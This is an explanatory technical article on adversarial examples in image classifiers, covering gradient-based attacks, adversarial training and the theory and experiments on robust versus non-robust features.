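# Why adversarial examples arise from robust and non-robust features during training

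## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier get it wrong. This change is called the perturbation, Δ. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that takes in an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score.

In the standard illustration, GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then moved each number in the image up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

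Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had introduced the term a year earlier, after finding such an example for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half the answers were still right.

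### Limits on the perturbation, and two kinds of accuracy

Without a limit, Δ could replace the panda with a real gibbon. The limit is the perturbation radius ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of Δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the largest change to any single coordinate. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

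CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the difference between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every number to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Changing them all by the full 8 steps gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 rules out. But the ℓ2 limit would allow one number to change by half its range if the rest stayed the same, or every number to change by about two steps. Both limits are crude stand-ins for whether a person would notice a change, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can exceed either limit without anyone noticing.

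Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. Researchers usually can't compute that perturbation exactly for a large network, so they measure accuracy against the strongest attack they have, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy that scored 56.1% against a simple attack and 45.8% against one that took more steps, with the same limit on perturbation size.

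### Descent on the weights, ascent on the inputs

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training starts from a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each one. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

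new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss,

where η is a small step size. Repeating this on the original training inputs is standard training.

An attack uses the same calculus with the roles exchanged. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker moves the input in the direction that raises the loss L. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

Δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

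Every coordinate moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The reason for using only the sign is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is the inner product of a weight vector w with the input. Adding Δ changes the score by w · Δ, and under an ℓ∞ limit the most damaging Δ moves each coordinate by ε with or against the sign of its weight. If there are n coordinates and the average absolute weight is c, the score shifts by εcn. This shift grows with n even though the limit per coordinate stays the same, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

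For a deep network the gradient is only a local guide, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + a · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ))).

Here a is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any coordinate that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. The method is called descent because it descends the negative loss, which is the same as ascending the loss. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To test how much the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare perturbation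 with a much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

Adversarial training puts the two procedures together. Its goal is to find weights that make the following quantity small, on average over the data:

max L(x + Δ, y) over all Δ of size at most ε,

where y is the correct label. In practice the training alternates. An attack perturbs a batch of training inputs against the current weights; the weights then take one descent step on the loss at those perturbed inputs, with the correct labels kept. The new weights have different weak points, so the attack starts afresh for the next batch. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies the weight step when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for ordinary networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily all the same.

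How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. In an early version with the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large radii, a network trained this way can fit the narrow range of examples that the one-step attack produces without gaining any robustness to PGD. They trained their own CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD.

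### How large the gap is now

Standard training gives almost no protection. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack. Adversarial training gives much better protection but lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects figures for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark and limit, next to the best clean accuracy of any model without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

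| Benchmark and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Best clean accuracy without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4 | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the gap was over 41 points for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, so there has been real progress. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Part of the difference from the last column is due to network design, since the record holders in standard classification often use a different one. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with a standard model of the same or a related design. The robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the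 ℓ∞ limit and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### Accurate networks with shared weaknesses

High accuracy on images that a network never saw in training is normally good evidence that it has learned something true about the classes. It is therefore odd that a change no person can see can make the network misclassify those images. A perturbation made for one network also often fools another. This transfer is hard to explain if attacks only exploit irregularities that each network gets from its random initialization and its particular training images.

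Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and training a network of the same design on each. They then perturbed test images just enough to make the first network misclassify all of them. The second network got 5.9% of these wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was weak, but when they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. Enlarged perturbations made for the second network gave the first an error rate of 27%.

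Transfer between modern networks can be much stronger, depending on their design. The attack in *NAT* (2025), which was built to transfer, succeeded 84.0% of the time on average across 16 ImageNet architectures, but 25.0% of the time across seven transformers, which process images using attention.

Different networks become vulnerable to similar adversarial perturbations very early in training. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) started two networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after every training step. The directions began to line up within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had started to improve. Because the starting weights were independent, the agreement must come from the data or something else the two networks share.

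Adversarial training changes which perturbations transfer. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples made on a normally trained copy, its accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on clean images. Examples made on a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. The robust network shares its remaining weaknesses mostly with networks trained the same way.

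Explanations of all this fall into a few families, which are not exclusive:

- **High-dimensional geometry.** In a space with thousands of dimensions, most inputs may lie close to the boundary of any classifier, however good. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) contains a theorem of this type, under its own model of how the data arise, and derives from it that two classifiers with almost no errors have adversarial perturbations in common.
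- **Too few data.** A training set that is large enough for high clean accuracy may be far too small to settle where the boundary should run around each example.
- **Limited network size.** A boundary that keeps clear of a whole box around every input is more complicated than one that only separates the inputs themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks end up predicting a single class for everything when trained against PGD, although standard training of the same networks worked.
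- **Features.** The data may contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and training may lead networks to rely on them.

The feature account would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the same perturbation will fool any two networks that learn the same fragile pattern from the data. For a small enough network, one can try to prove whether training favours such patterns by analysing how gradient descent changes the weights.

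### A two-layer network, neuron by neuron

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, work with a network of two layers. An input X is a list of P patches, each holding d numbers, much as one might cut a photograph into small squares. Every class i has m neurons of its own. Neuron r of class i has a weight vector wᵢᵣ, also of d numbers, and it processes the patches xₚ as follows:

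1. It takes the inner product ⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩ with each patch. The result is large when the patch points in the same direction as the weights, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they are opposed.
2. It passes each result z through an activation function, the smoothed ReLU. The output is 0 for negative z, z^q / (qϱ^(q−1)) for z between 0 and a threshold ϱ, and z − (1 − 1/q)ϱ above the threshold. With q = 3, the main case, doubling a small z multiplies the output by eight.
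3. It adds up the outputs over all patches.

The second layer just adds the neurons of each class. Writing σ for the activation, the score of class i is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩),

and training changes only the weight vectors.

Each coordinate of each weight vector starts as an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The vector then has a length of about 1, but its inner product with any fixed unit vector is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. At the start, a neuron therefore has a small, random overlap with every pattern in the data, and no pattern has an advantage.

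For adversarial training, Li and Li use a one-step attack that lowers the score F_y of the correct class:

X̃ = X + Clip(η̃ · ∇(−F_y(X))),

where the gradient is with respect to the input, η̃ is the attack's step size, and Clip cuts back any coordinate of the step that exceeds ε. Every weight vector then takes a descent step on the loss at X̃, with a much smaller step size η. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this attack uses the gradient itself and not just its sign. As long as the network responds weakly to its inputs, as it does early in training, the perturbations are therefore small too.

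The theorems about this network hold "for sufficiently large d", meaning above some dimension whose value they do not give. An error of o(1) shrinks towards zero as d grows, so it eventually stays below any fixed positive target, such as 1%. "With high probability" means with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(log² d)), where Ω hides a constant factor, so the chance of an exception falls faster than any fixed power of 1/d. As d grows, the numbers of training examples and training steps grow as powers of d, m grows as a power of log d, and η shrinks. Such results can show which of two quantities eventually outgrows the other, but they do not give an error rate for a particular network. The patches used in practice can also be small. A 3-by-3 patch of a colour image, a common size for the first layer of an image network, has d = 27.

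## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

Testing the feature account requires an exact definition of a pattern in the data and of what it means for a small perturbation to reverse one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave definitions that much of the later work builds on. These definitions cover two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1.

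Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns a real number. Examples are the brightness of one pixel and a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph is. The researchers shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times stronger.

A feature is *ρ-useful*, for a number ρ above zero, if

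E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever f has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how strongly f correlates with the label. With the scaling above, it can't exceed 1. If the correlation is negative, −f is useful instead.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for a number γ above zero, if

E[min y · f(x + Δ)] ≥ γ,

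where the minimum runs over all allowed perturbations Δ, separately for each input. This average is the feature's worst-case correlation.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its worst-case correlation is negative. A feature whose correlation only weakens under attack, say from 0.9 to 0.01, still counts as robust, with γ = 0.01.

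These definitions don't mention human perception, so they don't determine whether people can see a given non-robust feature. They also need to be adjusted for more than two classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature for class c as robust if it stays correlated with c under attack, and as non-robust if it becomes correlated with another class instead. Under this definition, a feature that the attack only turns into noise is neither robust nor non-robust.

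### Why standard training treats both kinds alike

Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted vote. It computes b + Σ w_f · f(x), where b is a constant and each feature f has a weight w_f, and it outputs the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))].

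The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the loss equals −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)]. Each feature enters the loss only through its correlation with the label. Suppose two features both have a correlation of 0.5, and an attack lowers one correlation to 0.4 and the other to −0.3. Gradient descent on this loss raises both features' weights at the same rate.

Common losses, such as cross-entropy, are nonlinear and also depend on how the features vary together. But they too use only the values of f at the original inputs, not the values at x + Δ, which determine whether a feature is robust.

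Standard training doesn't necessarily lead a network to learn non-robust features. The loss doesn't penalize them, so whether the network learns them depends on factors such as how common each feature is in the data and how gradient descent moves the weights. Li and Li showed that a network in their patch model can bring the standard loss close to zero using either the robust features alone or the non-robust features alone.

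Adversarial training does include the values at x + Δ. With a single feature and a positive weight w, the adversarial version of the loss above is −w times the worst-case correlation (leaving out b), so any weight on a non-robust feature raises the loss. With several features, the attacker must choose one Δ for all of them, and the worst choice for one may be harmless to another, so the worst-case correlations of single features don't determine how robust a combination is.

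### A worked example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

The definitions grew out of a simple data model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Given y, the other d coordinates are independent and normally distributed, each with mean ηy and variance 1. For example, d might be 10,000 and η 0.03.

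A single weak coordinate is almost useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them keeps the mean at 0.03y, but because their noise terms are independent, the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

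An attacker who can move every coordinate by up to 0.06 can shift each weak coordinate against the label, changing its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The mean of their average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the average's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The shift is only 6% of the standard deviation of a single weak coordinate's noise. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which doesn't change its sign.

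In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, which the attack lowers to 0.84. The most useful feature in this model is the average of the weak coordinates, scaled to variance 1. Its correlation with the label is 0.95, but it is non-robust because the attack lowers that correlation to −0.95.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for this data, any classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its error rate on clean inputs. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%. The proof works because attacked inputs look like rare clean ones. If an attacker shifts the weak coordinates of a class +1 input whose strong feature is right, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak coordinates now point to −1. A clean input of class −1 looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. These conflicting inputs make up 5% of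 the clean data, so a classifier with a total error rate of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of them and must follow the weak coordinates on at least four fifths. Following the weak coordinates gives the wrong answer on attacked inputs, so the classifier can get at most a fifth of the 95% whose strong feature is right, which is 19% of all inputs.

A classifier that ignores the weak coordinates is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier produces this solution, which lowers clean accuracy by almost five points. So in this model, part of the accuracy gap between standard and robust networks comes from the data, and more training examples would not remove that part.

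These numbers depend heavily on the noise being independent across coordinates. If the noise in every pair of weak coordinates had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and its accuracy would be about 62%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far more correlated than that, so the model doesn't apply to the raw pixels of real images. Still, Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored features whose correlation was below a certain strength. Standard training on only the more strongly correlated features produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker ones raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

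### How a feature changes class with the attack

Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations are allowed. For features that are linear in the input, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, wrote this dependence as a formula. If f(x) = a · x / s, where s is the standard deviation of a · x, then

worst-case correlation = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖* / s.

Here ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a, the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a · x. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries, and under an ℓ2 limit, it is a's Euclidean length. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to x, so the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate where a's entry is largest in absolute value, and the dual norm is that absolute value.

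The same reasoning gives the accuracy of the two features in the Tsipras model under different attacks:

| Attack | Strong feature | Average of the weak coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.9% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.02 | 95% | 84% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.06 | 95% | 0.1% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | 0% | 84% |
| ℓ1, ε = 2 | 0% | 99.9% |

Under the ℓ1 limit, the strong feature is non-robust and the average of the 10,000 other coordinates is robust. A total change of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but the same change spread over the other coordinates moves their average by only 0.0002.

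Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier for this data can resist both the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.06 and the ℓ1 attack with ε = 2. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The ℓ1 attacker can make the strong feature of a class +1 input look like class −1, and the ℓ∞ attacker can make the weak coordinates of a class −1 input look like class +1. Both altered inputs then have a strong feature typical of −1 and weak coordinates typical of +1, so the classifier can't tell them apart, and any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

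Whether a feature is robust depends on the radius ε as well as the norm. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues define a feature for linear classifiers as non-robust when ε is at least as large as the feature's mean within a class. This definition does not require normally distributed noise. Under it, the weak coordinates are robust at ε = 0.02 and non-robust from 0.03 upwards, and the strong feature, whose mean is 0.90, becomes non-robust at ε = 0.90.

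That last case also shows that a feature can have a negative correlation with the label under attack and still predict it accurately. At ε = 0.95 the strong feature is non-robust under both definitions, yet its sign still matches the label 95% of the time. The attack leaves the feature at 0.05 on the correct side when it is right but pushes it to 1.95 on the wrong side when it is wrong, and these few large values pull the average below zero.

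Ilyas and colleagues also explain geometrically how a feature's robustness depends on the attack. They consider two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance. A standard classifier for such data in effect measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's limit is a Euclidean length. A step of length 0.3 covers three standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.3 standard deviations where it is 1. An attacker can therefore exploit the directions in which the data vary little. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training with a larger ε brings the classifier's measure of distance closer to Euclidean length.

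### Useful features that are mixed with noise

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. He tested the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. When perturbations were limited in ℓ2 norm, the patterns with fine detail were less robust than the others but also less useful, and no pattern was both useful and non-robust. Goh then constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways.

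One way to build a useful, non-robust feature is to add up all the patterns below some level of robustness, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Like the average in the Tsipras model, this sum combines many features that are nearly useless alone into one that is useful but non-robust.

The other was to mix a robust, useful pattern with a non-robust pattern that does not predict the label. To illustrate this with the Tsipras model, suppose the input has one more coordinate, n, which is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Scaling n to variance 1 gives n/0.01, which an attacker with ε = 0.06 can move by 6. The mixture (x₁ + n/0.01)/√2 has a correlation of 0.64 with the label and a worst-case correlation of −3.65. It meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although everything useful in it comes from the robust x₁.

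A non-robust feature can have a fragile part that contributes nothing to accuracy. This is a problem for the feature account, which attributes adversarial examples to networks' reliance on patterns that predict the label. If all non-robust features were like this, a network could drop the fragile parts without losing accuracy, and adversarial examples would instead be a flaw in what networks learn.

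Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such mixtures. But in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that mixtures can't explain the result of one of their experiments. They perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a particular wrong class, for instance every dog to "cat", and then trained a new network on the perturbed images with the wrong labels. If the first network had relied on mixtures, the perturbations would have flipped only the useless part. The robust part would still have indicated a dog, so the new network would have learned to call dogs cats. Instead, it classified ordinary test images far better than chance.

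This is a good argument that some of the features which attacks flip are useful in their own right. It doesn't show how many others are mixtures, and the definition still doesn't separate the two cases. Goh called finding one that does an open problem. The line between robust and non-robust features may also be blurred. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), the non-robust features of networks rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. A classifier trained on images in which only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful.

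Usefulness is also an average, so a useful feature can point to the wrong class on a particular clean image. Each weak coordinate in the Tsipras model does so for 48.8% of inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for this in 50,000 ImageNet images. On 4.3% of them, a standard network was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right. The reverse was true of 10.0%. When they filtered out the fine detail in the images that only the standard network got wrong, it got 31.8% of them right. They conclude that non-robust features had misled it. Some of that recovery may be an artefact. Any two networks disagree on some images, and since the standard network had failed on every image in this group, changing the images could raise its score but not lower it.

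### Three meanings of the word "feature"

So far, "feature" has meant a function of the input. Papers on adversarial examples also use the word for a direction in the data or a direction in the learned weights, and a claim that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

In the patch model of Li and Li, a feature is a fixed vector of length 1 that appears in inputs of a certain class. Whether a feature is robust depends on how strongly it appears, not on the vector itself. In the inputs that contain them, robust features appear at a strength much larger than ε, and non-robust ones at a strength of about ε or less.

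Treating features as directions instead of functions can change what is being studied without anyone noticing. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a small network to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. Citing the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, Elimadi called 30 of the numbers robust and multiplied them by 6.0, and called the other 70 non-robust and multiplied them by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network ignored exactly those 70, while standard training kept all 100 in some settings. But this task has no class labels, so "useful" no longer has its original meaning. Under the squared-error loss, ignoring one of the scaled-down numbers also adds about 900 times less error than ignoring one of the scaled-up ones. The experiment shows that adversarial training makes the network ignore scaled-down inputs.

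It is also unclear whether the non-robust features of real networks behave like fixed directions. If they did, they might transfer from one image to another. Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of images that the standard network had misclassified with the coarse content of images it had classified correctly. The network gave the combined image the misclassified image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. The fine detail seems to mislead the network only together with the rest of its own image, which fits a non-linear function better than a direction. But a fixed pattern too weak to overturn a confident classification would give the same result.

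In the third meaning, used in *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), a feature is the weight vector of a hidden neuron. In their theory, standard training leaves a small, fragile mixture of many data patterns in each weight vector, and adversarial training removes that mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore say that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes non-robust ones. This seems to contradict Li and Li's finding that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and strengthens robust ones. The data models differ, but much of the conflict comes from the different meanings of "feature", since a weight vector can lose one of the data patterns in it and otherwise stay almost the same.

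The word "feature" has further meanings in other fields. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compares three formal definitions of a feature: a gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, a function derived from the last hidden layer, and a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. In interpretability research, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the variety of meanings to real disagreement about the level at which one should analyse a network.

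The function is the most general of the three meanings of "feature" in work on adversarial examples, because each direction defines a function. A data direction u gives the function ⟨u, x⟩, and a neuron with weight vector w gives the activation of ⟨w, x⟩. One can apply the test of Ilyas and colleagues to either, but the results can differ. A neuron whose weights contain both a robust direction u and a non-robust direction v, like the mixture Goh describes, is a single function, and one can't tell from its worst-case correlation which direction made it useful. Li and Li avoid this problem by writing the weight vector as approximately A·u + B·v and tracking A and B separately during training.

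## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

Li and Li can measure how much of each feature a neuron contains because they chose the feature directions themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters. They made four rewritten versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, in each of which, as nearly as they could manage, only one kind of feature predicted the label. They then trained a new network on each set with standard training and tested it on ordinary photographs.

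### Images that match a network's representation

The "robust" dataset starts from a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, that Ilyas and colleagues had adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Let g(x) be its features for an image x, that is, the outputs of its last hidden layer. For each training image x with label y, the procedure is:

1. Draw a second training image at random, whatever its class.
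2. Change the second image's pixels by gradient descent to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the changed image. This takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1.
3. Store x_r with the label y.

The new image has nearly the same values as x for every feature the robust network uses, so those features still predict y. All other features should keep their values from the second image, whose class is unrelated to y, so they should be useless for predicting y. This relies on descent on the robust network's features leaving all others unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues state as an assumption but could not enforce.

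The control experiment repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one. Each control image looks mostly like the second image but has the label of the first. The table shows how well networks trained on each set classified the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
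| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

After standard training on the "robust" dataset, a network classified about half the images correctly under an attack that almost always fools ordinary networks. Since only the data had changed, Engstrom and colleagues point out that this rules out any claim that gradient descent, the ResNet design or excess weights make a network vulnerable regardless of the data. The control shows that matching representations doesn't produce robustness by itself. Ilyas and colleagues also got the same results when the new network's design differed from that of the network that supplied g, so the images don't simply encode that network's weights. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, and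 attacks on a different loss lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points.

The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because of overfitting and partly because the rewritten images differ from ordinary ones. Under attack at a limit of 0.25, a network trained on the "robust" dataset correctly classified 77.33% of its training images, 62.49% of test images rewritten in the same way, and 48.27% of ordinary test images.

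### Adversarial examples with the attack's label

The other two datasets provide a more direct test of whether perturbations contain useful features. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class t, and ran 100 steps of PGD against a standard ResNet-50 to make it classify the image as t. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.5, so the image looked the same to a person. They then labeled the perturbed image t.

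In the random-target set, the target class t is equally likely to be any of the ten classes. In the permutation set, t is always the class after the image's original one in CIFAR-10's list, with the last class wrapping around to the first. To a person, nine tenths of the labels in the random-target set and all of the labels in the permutation set look wrong.

A new network trained only on the random-target set classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and one trained only on the permutation set classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original images. The first two networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the results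 don't depend on quirks of the original test images.

The random-target result shows that oddities of the first network cannot fully explain PGD perturbations. If the perturbations had exploited only those oddities, a new network could still have learned to predict the training labels from them, but it would have relied on patterns that are useless in ordinary images and done no better than chance on the test set.

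If a classifier trained on adversarial images with random target labels does well on clean images, that doesn't show that the useful patterns are non-robust, because a small perturbation can nudge a robust feature even though it can't reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, when ε is 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them at first. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each image's label, which raises the correlation to 0.1. That is enough for a classifier to learn that positive values mean "cat", and this rule is correct for every clean image.

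The set with permuted labels is the harder test because its robust features point to the wrong class. Every dog is labeled "cat", and the same nudge only moves the feature from −1 to −0.9, which doesn't help. A network that relied on robust features would learn the wrong classes and score close to 0% on the test set. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must often have followed the pattern in the perturbation instead of what a person can see.

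In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features contribute to the two results. He took ten linear features, one per class, from a robust linear classifier. Because they are linear, he could verify by formula that they resist ℓ2 perturbations of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on only these features. When trained on the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so robust features leak into that set. When trained on the permutation set, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance.

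Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger part of the result than in his comparison. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since non-linear robust features may leak more.

Ilyas and colleagues had run a related check by making the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features for the attack to use. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that the new network assigned to the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of the permutation set.

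| Network attacked | Targets | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Standard | Permutation | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Adversarially trained | Permutation | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the attack could use few non-robust features, the new network learned the permutation from the visible content. The 25.2% for random targets is close to Goh's estimate of the leak, although the two experiments measure it differently.

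Other researchers have reproduced these results, but they disagree about what the results imply. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), an exchange in the online journal *Distill*, describes how two commentators who were sceptical at first wrote their own code for the relabelled sets and found the effect. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the permutation. Theorists have also proved that some simple networks can learn from perturbations.

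### Learning from another network's mistakes

A new network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

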